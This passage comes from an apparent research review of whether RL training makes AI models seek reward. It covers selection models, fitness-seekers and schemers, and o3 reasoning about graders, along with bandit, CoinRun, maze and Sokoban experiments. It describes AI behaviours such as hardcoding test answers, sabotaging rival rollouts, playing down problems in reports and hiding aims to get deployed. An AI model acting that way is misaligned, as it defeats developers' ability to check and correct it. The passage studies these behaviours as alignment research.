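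A second prediction separates the effect of RL from the effect of training on text about AI. To refute it, researchers would have to meet all the conditions for refuting the first. They would also have to replicate the result in a model trained without text about AI, show that it persists after they remove stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or trace it convincingly to RL dynamics alone.

The condition about influencing the reward signal makes the first prediction harder to falsify than if it used Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which concerns only choices. A model that always accepted an offer of reward in place of working code, but never touched the grader, would meet the definition without contradicting the prediction. This difference also weakens a piece of evidence Turner cites, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never rewrote its reward function.

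### Selection across many tasks

On the opposing side, Højmark and colleagues expect continued RL to make models rely more on the grader's preferences, because tracking them is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. For example, a habit of asking what the grader probably checks could be reinforced on coding tasks, essays and math problems, while a habit of checking for empty lists is reinforced on some coding tasks. They add that models that better understand their own situation should discover the strategy earlier in the same amount of RL.

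Turner anticipated this in a 2022 essay. He acknowledged that if an agent were trained on everything from mazes to sonnets, every task might reinforce its reward-directed thinking, while habits specific to one task might be reinforced only by that task. He answered that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. That is true of the behaviour, but the argument from breadth is about how much training strengthens each way of producing that behaviour.

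In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris offer a general method for such questions. They study cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much removing it would change the probabilities of those actions, which could be measured with a KL divergence. To predict which patterns will gain influence, they draw a causal graph that runs from the model's actions, through passed tests and the reward model's score, to reward, and from reward to influence over the deployed model. A pattern is fit if the actions it favours increase its own influence.

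Kludges can be as fit as reward-seekers and schemers, but they have a weakness on unfamiliar tasks. When a model has no habit tailored to a new kind of task but can work out what would score well, the update gives more influence to whichever general motive prompted it to work that out. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to pretraining, which strengthens general rules of language more than the memory of any one text because the rules help across many texts. They concede that the weakness may not matter if developers use only a few reward functions, since one motive for each could be enough to earn the maximum reward.

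They forecast by combining fitness with a prior, treating fitness like evidence in Bayesian inference. The considerations in the prior favour different outcomes. A single goal may take fewer parameters to encode than many habits, but habits take less time to run. There are far more possible long-term goals than reward-like ones, which favours schemers. But a schemer that only collects reward during training never uses the rest of its reasoning, which might degrade and leave a reward-seeker. Nobody has quantified these considerations, so most of the disagreement may come from the prior.

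Even a single update can be ambiguous. Suppose a model loses reward because it refuses to hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Training might give it the goal of passing tests by any means, or the belief that developers want hardcoded answers. In the second case, the model should stop hardcoding once developers correct that belief.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the order of events could make their method fail. For example, a model penalized early for a crude hack may never try a subtle version that would have earned reward. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), describes an omission that may be larger. Advanced systems may form their motives mainly by reflecting on them or by passing ideas between instances, and the causal graph includes neither process.

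### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, puts the argument from breadth into equations. It sorts rollouts into those that reason about how to get reward and those that do not. If p is the share of reward-seeking rollouts on some task, the expected reward is

J = p s + (1 − p) l.

Here s is the reward-seeking skill, the average reward of the rollouts that reason about reward. The local skill l is the average reward of the other rollouts, which rely on habits suited to the task. RL raises p when s is greater than l and lowers it when s is less than l.

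Both skills also improve with practice, and the one the model uses more often improves faster. The post calls the speed of improvement *learnability*. Reward-seeking can win on a single task either by starting with a higher skill, provided local habits don't improve too quickly, or by starting level and improving fast enough to pull ahead.

The same competition takes place under weighted imitation. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 is reward-seeking, and these rollouts earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.4. Each round of perfect reweighting multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 999 and are almost even after 17 rounds, since 1.5 to the power of 17 is about 985. Now suppose the local skill rises by 0.02 a round until it also reaches 0.6.

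| Round | Reward-seeking share, local skill fixed at 0.4 | Reward-seeking share, local skill rising to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 17 | 49.7% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 96.2% | 0.8% |

In the first case, a developer who watched only the average reward would notice little change for a long time. After ten rounds, the reward-seeking share has grown 55-fold, but the average reward has risen only from 0.400 to 0.411. In the second case, reward-seeking becomes eight times as common and then stops growing, because it no longer earns more reward than the alternative.

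The first case needs a steady supply of unfamiliar tasks. If the model saw the same tasks every round and the tests always gave the same result for the same rollout, one perfect round of filtering would remove every failing rollout. Both kinds of rollout would then earn 1, so the odds would grow by a factor of 1.5 once and then stop growing. Variety matters because the model has to learn local habits again for each new kind of task, while a tendency to think about the grader may carry over.

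*Physics of RL* calls this carrying-over *transfer*. With many identical tasks that influence one another equally, adding tasks has the same effect as raising the learnabilities. If reward-seeking skill transfers well and local skill hardly transfers, then in most cases reward-seeking wins given enough environments. The post calls the smallest sufficient number the critical diversity. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments gave the same pattern, under the assumption that reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill.

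The conclusion depends mostly on those assumptions. The post also treats the two skills as independent, so learning to program better without thinking about the grader doesn't improve rollouts in which the model does think about it. The post acknowledges that this is unrealistic. A model that knows exactly what the tests check still has to write the code. If local skill helped reward-seeking rollouts but reward-seeking skill didn't help local ones, reward-seeking would win out more easily. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if reward-seeking merely relies on local skill in each environment, a model might do better to develop that skill and skip the extra reasoning about reward.

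Another comment is that arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work also transfer across many environments. The equations imply that RL on varied tasks favours general strategies over narrow ones, but they contain nothing specific to reward. To conclude that RL produces reward-seeking, one must also show that it favours reward-seeking over other general strategies, including an honest attempt to do what the user asked.

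### What the choice of algorithm changes

This reasoning doesn't depend on a policy gradient. In the example, the model imitates its own rollouts in proportion to their reward, and reward-seeking spreads because reward-seeking rollouts succeed more often. The argument from selection therefore still applies if a developer replaces GRPO with expert iteration, and switching from expert iteration to GRPO doesn't by itself create a reward-seeker.

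The algorithm does affect speed. Halving the starting frequency of the rarer kind of rollout to one in 2,000 adds fewer than two rounds of perfect reweighting. The same change roughly doubles the time an exact policy gradient takes to reach even odds when a single adjustable number controls the choice between the two kinds of rollout, because the gradient is proportional to how often the model samples the rarer kind. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the policy gradient unchanged but cuts the growth factor under reweighting to 1.14, so reaching even odds takes about 52 rounds instead of 17.

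The training rule also affects the balance between equally rewarded motives. Suppose an honest motive produces 10% of a model's rollouts, a desire for approval produces 5%, and the other 85% fail. Both motives always earn the full reward. Reweighting keeps their ratio at two to one, as it did for the correct and hardcoded programs. An exact policy gradient with one logit for each of the three groups raises the ratio to about ten to one by the time 95% of rollouts succeed. More generally, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that among equally rewarded policies in such a mixture, the initially more common one keeps gaining on the others.

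A good starting point offers less protection when the unwanted behaviour earns more reward. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety research group Geodesic, a model can do a task faithfully and succeed 80% of the time, or hack it and succeed every time. If hacking starts out rare enough, the policy first learns the faithful method through policy gradient updates, but it switches to hacking with enough further training. The updates are also based on small samples, so some runs from an apparently safe starting point happen to sample the hack and learn it early.

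Geodesic applies the same equations to motives. If an aligned and a misaligned motive succeed equally often in training, which one dominates depends on how common each was before RL. Geodesic warns that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

### Rival targets that earn the same reward

Even if selection favours some general motive connected with being rewarded, it may not favour seeking reward itself. Redwood Research uses the term *fitness-seekers* for systems that aim at influence over the deployed model, or at something that closely causes it. Reward on the current episode is one such target. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single transcript. If developers train a model to confess its cheating and reward the confession separately, the work and the confession belong to different episodes, so a reward-seeker has no reason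 to lie to protect the earlier work.

Another possible target is the return on a single action, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …,

where t is the time of the action and γ discounts later rewards. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of a rollout. Every action then has the same return, equal to the reward for the episode, so systems aiming at either target behave identically. Training of this kind cannot favour one over the other.

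Details of the algorithm can favour one motive over another that would otherwise do equally well. Under PPO's clipping, a higher return brings no further increase in influence once an action's probability has changed enough. A motive that led the model to take large risks for an extraordinary return would therefore gain less influence than one that led it to aim directly at increasing that motive's influence. Under GRPO, a rollout that sabotaged the other attempts at its task would gain an advantage without doing better work. Redwood Research presents these as possibilities, not as observed behaviour.

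A third possible aim for a model is to be deployed, even at the cost of reward. RL may not separate a model with this aim from a reward-seeker, but developers' other decisions could, since they also test models, reject those that behave badly and adjust the training. If they keep adjusting until they no longer catch the model taking reward for useless work, they may have removed the reward-seeking or selected a model that hides its aim in order to be deployed.

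Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that misbehaviour in current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Its examples include hardcoded test answers, training on test data and reports that play down problems. It also concedes that models may produce poor work that looks good simply because they lack good habits for work that is hard to check, having received little feedback on it in training. If the grader changed, a fitness-seeker would mainly have to update its beliefs about what earns reward, so a few examples, or a description it trusts, should redirect its effort. A model with poor habits would need to practise the new skill.

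### Which assumptions researchers have measured

Turner's original argument assumed that thoughts about reward are absent when RL begins to shape a system's motives. In at least one large language model, such thoughts appeared during RL and became more common. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, follows o3 through part of its RL training for capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of rollouts in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Reasoning about graders and oversight more broadly increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs, the model reasoned about graders and oversight more often while the total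 length of its reasoning stayed roughly constant. Højmark and colleagues also measured a rise in reward-seeking itself over that run.

This is good evidence that rollouts contain reasoning about the grader that RL could reinforce, but it does not show that such reasoning raises reward. Testing that would require comparing the rewards of rollouts with and without it on the same training tasks, while allowing for the possibility that models reason about graders more on tasks they find hard. OpenAI also found little successful reward hacking in training over the same period, so successful hacks are unlikely to explain much of the growth in this reasoning.

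Ordinary skills make it easier to test how far RL depends on what a model already does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that a short run on mathematics mostly teaches a model to format its answers and raises the probability of successful solutions it could already produce. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they count as a modest real gain in reasoning. Turner's premise that RL strengthens what is already there therefore describes short runs better than long ones.

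Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether RL selects between policies a model already has. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered correctly when the question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, while Bob did the reverse. They then ran RL only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers but neither name. After training, the model answered only as Alice. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were the same apart from the label. Other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

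The experiment confirms that RL can change which policy a model expresses while leaving much of its underlying ability intact, as the selection arguments assume. However, the researchers built the two policies themselves and made them easy to tell apart. A pretrained model's motives may not be so separate. If the same computation produces both honest attempts and attempts to please the grader, a rewarded rollout strengthens both, and the division between p and 1 − p is no longer meaningful.

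Transfer is the least tested part of the case for reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes to fine-tune models so that reasoning about reward helps them on some tasks, make that reasoning common enough for RL to find, and train on one environment at a time. Researchers could then measure how far reasoning about reward and ordinary problem-solving skills each spread to environments outside training. If reasoning about reward spread no further, adding environments would give it no special advantage, and the predicted critical diversity might not exist.

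## Small agents trained from scratch

Unlike language models, small agents trained from random weights have not been pretrained on text about reward. If such an agent estimates which actions will lead to reward and chooses between them on that basis, it must have learned to do so from training on the task.

### Swapping the arms

Gwern objects to Turner's argument by comparing two networks that face the same choice. The task is a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot-machine arms, and at first only the left arm pays. The first network has no inputs. REINFORCE raises its probability of pulling left until it always pulls left. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps which arm pays, the network keeps pulling left. Further training has to undo the old preference before the network pulls right.

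The second network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it receives its past rewards as input. The experimenter trains it with the same algorithm on two arms that occasionally swap rewards. After a swap, the network pulls the wrong arm a few times, gets no reward, and switches to the other arm. It does this even with frozen weights, because the change happens in its internal state.

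Reward reinforced a habit in the first network, as Turner's account predicts. The second network uses reward to choose its actions, although REINFORCE multiplied its updates by the reward in the same way.

### How much evidence a switch takes

Suppose the good arm pays with probability 0.8 and the bad arm with probability 0.2, and the arms swap with probability 0.05 after each pull. Let b be the probability that the agent's current arm is the good one. After a pull that pays nothing, Bayes' rule gives

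b̂ = 0.2b / [0.2b + 0.8(1 − b)].

The arms may also swap before the next pull, so the agent should then believe

b′ = 0.95b̂ + 0.05(1 − b̂).

An agent that was certain which arm was good one step ago is 95% sure of it now. One failure lowers b̂ to 0.19/0.23, or about 83%, and allowing for a possible swap lowers b′ to 79%. A second failure lowers it to 49%, so the agent should switch. It has no reason to experiment, because a failure on one arm is exactly as informative as a success on the other. An agent that has seen only a long run of successes is never more than about 93% sure, and it should also switch after two failures.

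A cruder rule, which switches after any two failures in a row, earns about 0.70 per pull in the long run, while a network that always pulls left earns 0.50. Weighted imitation can use this difference as well as REINFORCE can. If the developer weights long episodes by their total reward, each perfect round of imitation multiplies the odds of the switching rule by about 1.39.

The crude rule requires remembering only the last result, so a network that copes with swaps may not be computing b. The two policies differ just after the agent switches arms. The Bayesian agent is only 51% sure of its new arm at that point and switches back after one failure, while the crude rule waits for a second.

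### Learning to learn from reward

By 2016, researchers had trained networks of the second kind using an approach called meta-RL. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights slowly over many related tasks, and the trained network then adapts to each new task through its activations.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 episodes of a two-armed bandit. Each episode had new payout rates and lasted 100 pulls, and the network's inputs included its last action and last reward. When they froze the weights and tested the network on new episodes, it did better than two standard hand-designed algorithms but worse than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this problem. When they removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

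Wang and colleagues' closest match to Gwern's example is a bandit whose two arms give a reward with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p jumps during the episode. The jumps are rare in some episodes and frequent in others, and the network can tell which kind of episode it is in only from its rewards. The network outperformed a standard learning rule that used the best fixed learning rate. When Wang and colleagues fitted learning rates to the network's choices, they found higher rates in the episodes with frequent jumps, where old rewards go out of date sooner.

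In two further experiments, the agent's behavior is harder to explain as repeating whichever action was just rewarded. In the first, one of eleven arms gives a reward of 5, nine give 1, and the last gives at most 1 but reveals which arm gives 5. Episodes last five pulls. Pulling the informative arm first yields 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 expected from a random pull among the other ten. But the remaining four pulls can then yield 5 each, for a total of about 20.6, whereas searching the ten arms one by one yields 11 on average. The trained network pulled the informative arm once, then switched to the arm it revealed.

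The second is a two-stage task from neuroscience. One first-stage action leads to room A three quarters of the time and to room B otherwise, and the other action does the reverse. One room gives a reward far more often than the other. Suppose the network takes the action that usually leads to B, lands in A by chance, and gets a reward. A system that repeats rewarded actions would take the same action again, but the network tended to switch to the action that usually leads to A. Neuroscientists conventionally interpret this pattern as planning with a model of the environment, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

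In concurrent work, *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained similar networks on larger bandits. With ten arms and 100 pulls, their network earned an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the Gittins approximation's 463.7.

### What the network remembers

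In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether such a network tracks anything like b. They compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on bandits with fixed payout rates. They trained a mapping from each system's internal states to the other's, then checked whether the mapped states produced equally good choices. The two kinds of agent earned almost the same reward, and each could approximately simulate the other.

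The match between internal states is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untrained networks often matched about as well. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* that even an untrained recurrent layer can keep a redundant record of past events, and a powerful enough mapping can work out the belief from that record. For the same reason, a researcher who uses a probe to read expected reward off a network's activations cannot conclude that RL put it there without also trying the probe on the network before RL.

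Kuo and colleagues trained standard meta-RL agents on bandits whose arms change over time and on other tasks with hidden states. The agents earned close to the optimal reward on most of these tasks, but their internal states were not the compact summary that a Bayesian agent needs. Adding a module that learned to predict the next observation and reward brought the states closer to that summary. Letting the policy gradient train the module as well brought no further improvement. In these agents, learning to predict did more than maximizing reward to produce compact beliefs about reward. On a version of the informative-arm task, the standard agent learned to pull the informative arm but did not consistently use the information it revealed. Wang and colleagues had made this information easier to read by giving the network a separate input for each possible reward.

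In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose that the agent's memory holds a belief about which task it is currently in, and that reward is evidence about the task. They tested this on a bandit where one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. For comparison, they trained a second agent, wiping its memory after every pull but telling it which task it was in from the second pull onwards. Knowing the task worked as well as remembering the rewards, since both agents guessed on the first pull and were right on the other nine, averaging 9.5 out of 10.

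In these experiments, "reward" refers both to the number that multiplies the training update and to the number the network receives as input. The two are usually equal, but an experimenter could flip the input so that the network received 1 after a failure and 0 after a success. The same training would then produce a network that abandons an arm after receiving a 1. With its weights frozen, the network would also act on false inputs, since it has no other information about whether an arm succeeded. It has learned to use the input to find the actions that training reinforced.

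Language models are transformers, which have no recurrent state but can look back over everything in their context. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments and found that it also learned from reward within its context. The transformer cached intermediate results while storing its experiences and looked them up when it had to decide, which differs from the standard methods of storing a value for each action or planning with a model. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) describes a transformer with hand-set weights that estimates how much reward a given policy will earn in an unfamiliar environment. Its error shrinks as the context grows. This shows that a transformer can perform such a computation, but not that training would produce it.

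### When reward becomes part of the policy

In all of these meta-RL experiments, the network can observe its reward or something that reveals it, the rewarded action varies between or within episodes so that no fixed habit does well, and the network has a memory in which to collect the evidence. If the left arm were always the rewarded one, a recurrent network that tracked its rewards would get no more reward than one that always pulled left, so training would not favor tracking.

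Ordinary RL on language models meets the last condition but often not the first, because the score usually arrives after the rollout has ended. A coding agent that can run some of the tests and read the results is closer to the bandit player. It can revise its program after a failure, and a policy that does so will pass more often.

Within a bandit, an agent chooses actions based on its beliefs about which ones give reward, which is a very simple form of reward-seeking. The experiments cannot show that a network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because a bandit has no task apart from the reward. The agents also pursue reward only within the range of tasks they trained on. Alver and Precup cite a simulated ant robot, trained by meta-RL to walk forwards, that could not learn to walk backwards when the reward required it. They explain that its training tasks did not include walking backwards,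 so its memory could not represent that possibility. Similarly, they say these agents do badly when rewards are rare because, without rewards, the agents have nothing with which to update their beliefs about the task.

### Imitation with the reward as an input

To find out why their network fell behind with 50 arms, Duan and colleagues trained the same network by supervised learning to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it then performed as well as that method. So the network was large enough to represent the better policy, but RL had failed to find it. The result also shows that plain imitation, with no reward weights or policy gradient, can produce a policy that responds to reward. The demonstrations came from a method that responds to reward, and the network could see the same rewards.

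Later methods generalize this. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes Algorithm Distillation, in which a transformer learns to predict the actions in another RL agent's training histories. Because the histories show an agent improving, the transformer can learn the improvement as well as the final behavior, and it adapts to new tasks without changing its weights. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) uses a related setup, in which each token combines an action with the reward it earned and the model is trained with the ordinary prediction loss.

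Another approach gives the network the reward in advance. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) trains a policy π(a | s, Z), where s is the state and Z is the return the rollout eventually achieved. Even a mediocre rollout shows how to get a mediocre return, so the network can learn from every rollout by ordinary maximum likelihood. At test time, the developer sets Z to a high return. The better-known Decision Transformer also takes the desired return as an input.

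The derivation starts from the same formula as the KL-penalized optimum, here for a joint distribution over rollouts τ and returns Z:

p*(τ, Z) ∝ p(τ, Z) exp(Z/β),

where p is the old distribution and β has the same role as before. Weighted imitation uses exp(Z/β) as the weight on each rollout. Kumar and colleagues instead split the joint distribution in two. The distribution of rollouts given a return, p(τ | Z), needs no weights. The exponential applies only to the distribution of returns that the developer will ask for.

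The coding model used its three approaches 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and they passed with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The variable Z is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Given Z = 1, a network that fits the data perfectly uses the approaches with probability 0.412, 0.294 and 0.294, the same as after one round of filtering. Given Z = 0, it uses them with probability 0.848, 0.152 and 0. The network has learned how each approach relates to reward, but its input determines whether it favors passing or failing. This is the clearest case in small agents of a policy that contains information about reward without pursuing it. Kumar and colleagues had to multiply a representation of Z into every intermediate layer to keep their network from ignoring it. They report that a significant gap remained between their method and the best RL algorithms.

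### Where imitating past successes goes wrong

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) proves that repeatedly asking a policy for success and imitating the result can fail to maximize reward. The paper studies methods that label each piece of experience with an outcome it achieved, such as reaching a certain place, and then train the policy to imitate that experience when given the outcome. Each round of training is equivalent to two steps. The first averages the policies for all the outcomes that the developer asked for while collecting data, and the second reweights that average toward the actions that achieve each outcome. Reweighting always improves the policy, but averaging can worsen it by more than reweighting improves it.

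The coding model also illustrates this. Suppose the developer asks for a pass in half the rollouts and a failure in the other half, pools the results, trains a new network on them and repeats. When asked for a pass, the network succeeds 52% of the time after one round and 59% after two, but it never exceeds about 73%, because each round mixes the best approach with those the network uses when asked to fail. If the developer always asks for a pass, the procedure is the same as repeated filtering, and the success rate approaches 100%.

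In this example the method only learns slowly and then stops improving. Eysenbach and colleagues construct a bandit with two equally common tasks in which one round of the procedure lowers the policies' reward by about 13%, and they prove that in some environments performance falls with every round. Larger networks or more data would not help, because the network is fitting the wrong distribution. The problem is worst when different tasks pass through similar situations but require different actions. It disappears when the developer collects data for a single outcome, because there is then nothing to average. Eysenbach and colleagues show that in this case the procedure becomes reward-weighted regression. When there are several outcomes, they propose correcting the learned policy by dividing it by the average policy.

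A network can learn from its own successes and receive the outcome as an input without moving toward the best policy. Whether imitation maximizes reward depends on where the samples come from.

### The coin at the end of the level

Many game-playing agents never observe their reward. They see the screen, and the reward affects them only through updates to their weights. The question for such an agent is what training has made its behavior depend on.

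In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, a proxy for reaching the coin.

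The share of coins collected can hide this. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline that moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding monsters and lava better, rather than by pursuing the coin.

It was easy to train agents out of the proxy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much better at going to the coin, even though they would have lost less than 2% of their reward by ignoring it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. The proxy was harder to train out in a maze game where the agent has to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in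 the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept using the corner as a guide even when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner, until that region was quite large.

Another game rewards the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested them on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. They sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

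PPO also trains a critic to predict how much reward is still to come, so one would expect the critic to internalize reward if any part of the system did. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from CoinRun. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

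The critic predicted success using a proxy that failed as soon as the coin moved. The policy relied on a different proxy and did not follow the critic. A system can therefore contain an explicit estimate of its reward, trained for that purpose, that does not influence its next action.

Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level but not from the reward. An agent that has learned to go to the coin would presumably also go to a coin that gave no reward, because the two coins would look the same on the screen. "It pursues the coin" and "it pursues reward" are therefore competing descriptions only if the agent has some way to tell whether a coin gives reward.

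### Editing the location of the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of the maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, they predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as the straight-line distance to the cheese. Always predicting the cheese would have been 71.4% accurate. Being closer to the cheese in a straight line made the agent more likely to go to it, even when the walking distance was the same. This fits co-author Turner's picture of a trained policy as a collection of patterns that different situations activate.

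A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, and eleven of them track where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these eleven channels with ones from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of decision in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. When they raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the cheese.

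The edits gave only partial control. Some locations were hard to steer the agent to, particularly those far from the route to the corner, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit. The network must therefore also track the cheese outside the eleven channels. Mini and colleagues found a representation of where a goal is, and the edits show that it affects behavior. It does not represent reward, since an edited agent heads for an empty square where it will earn nothing.

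### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead. Agents trained with model-free RL play it well even though they are given no explicit model of the game to plan with.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on one such agent to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the raw picture of the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent appeared to abandon some that turned out to be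 blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, its plans improved.

To test whether the plans guide the agent's moves, they built levels with a short solution and a long one and edited the activations to favor the long one. Editing the final layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size from untrained probes did so in 27.8% of cases for walking and 4.1% for box-pushing. The effect on box-pushing was smaller in the first layer, where the edits succeeded in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for untrained probes. Overall, the results are strong evidence that the agent acts on plans it has formed internally.

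A group at the research organization FAR.AI found more of the mechanism in a similar network. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a representation of the plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. It also shows that training encourages the agent to walk in circles at the start of some levels, which gives it extra time to compute. The group's later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), identifies channels that store the future pushes in each direction. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a planned route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

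These results support the more general part of Gwern's objection. An algorithm that does not plan can train a network that does, just as an algorithm that only reinforces past actions can train one that weighs its rewards. But the Sokoban plans are about squares, boxes and walls. They end with boxes on the target squares, which is also what counts as success, so the steering experiments show that a plan guides the agent but not that the agent represents the reward for completing it.

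## Expert iteration and policy gradients compared in language models

Researchers can train one copy of a language model on its own filtered successes and another with a policy gradient method such as PPO or GRPO, then compare the results. If the policy gradient method did much better, the advantage might come from something that imitation can't supply, which could be a learned pursuit of reward. In practice, each method does better in some comparisons, and most of the differences have simpler explanations.

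### One round on a math problem

Suppose a model attempts a math problem eight times and gets it right twice. Expert iteration drops the six wrong attempts and any duplicate correct one, pools the rest with correct attempts at other problems, and often trains on this pool for several passes before sampling again.

GRPO uses all eight attempts. Each one gets the advantage

A = (r − mean) / std,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so a right attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. PPO also learns from both kinds, but it compares the reward with the predictions of a critic, so tokens in the same attempt can have different advantages. Both algorithms discard the batch after a few updates and sample again.

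| Right attempts out of 8 | Filtering: right / wrong | GRPO: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 / 0 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | 1 / 0 | 0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 / none | 0 / none |

Neither filtering nor GRPO learns anything from a problem the model always fails, but they weight easy problems differently. With eight attempts per problem, filtering gives a problem with seven successes seven times the influence of a problem with one, while GRPO gives the correct attempts the same total weight for both.

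### Llama 2 on grade-school problems

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the solutions supplied with the problems. For expert iteration, they sampled 96 answers per question, kept the distinct correct ones and retrained the original pretrained model on them. Repeating this process stopped helping after two rounds. For PPO, they continued training the fine-tuned model, sampling four answers per question.

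The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model answered 41% of test questions correctly. Expert iteration raised this to 48%, and PPO raised it to 44%, or 46% with a learned reward model. The 13-billion-parameter model started at 48% and reached 53% with expert iteration and 51% with PPO, with or without the learned reward model. PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 attempts, roughly a tenth as many as expert iteration used, though both took about a day to train.

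Neither advantage was stable. When Havrilla and colleagues started from pretrained models without the supplied solutions, PPO led by one percentage point on GSM8K, while expert iteration led by 14 points or more on SVAMP, another set of word problems. In this setting, they cut expert iteration from 96 attempts per question to four. It then needed no more samples than PPO on GSM8K and lost only a few points of accuracy. Much of PPO's apparent sample efficiency therefore came from expert iteration taking more samples than it needed.

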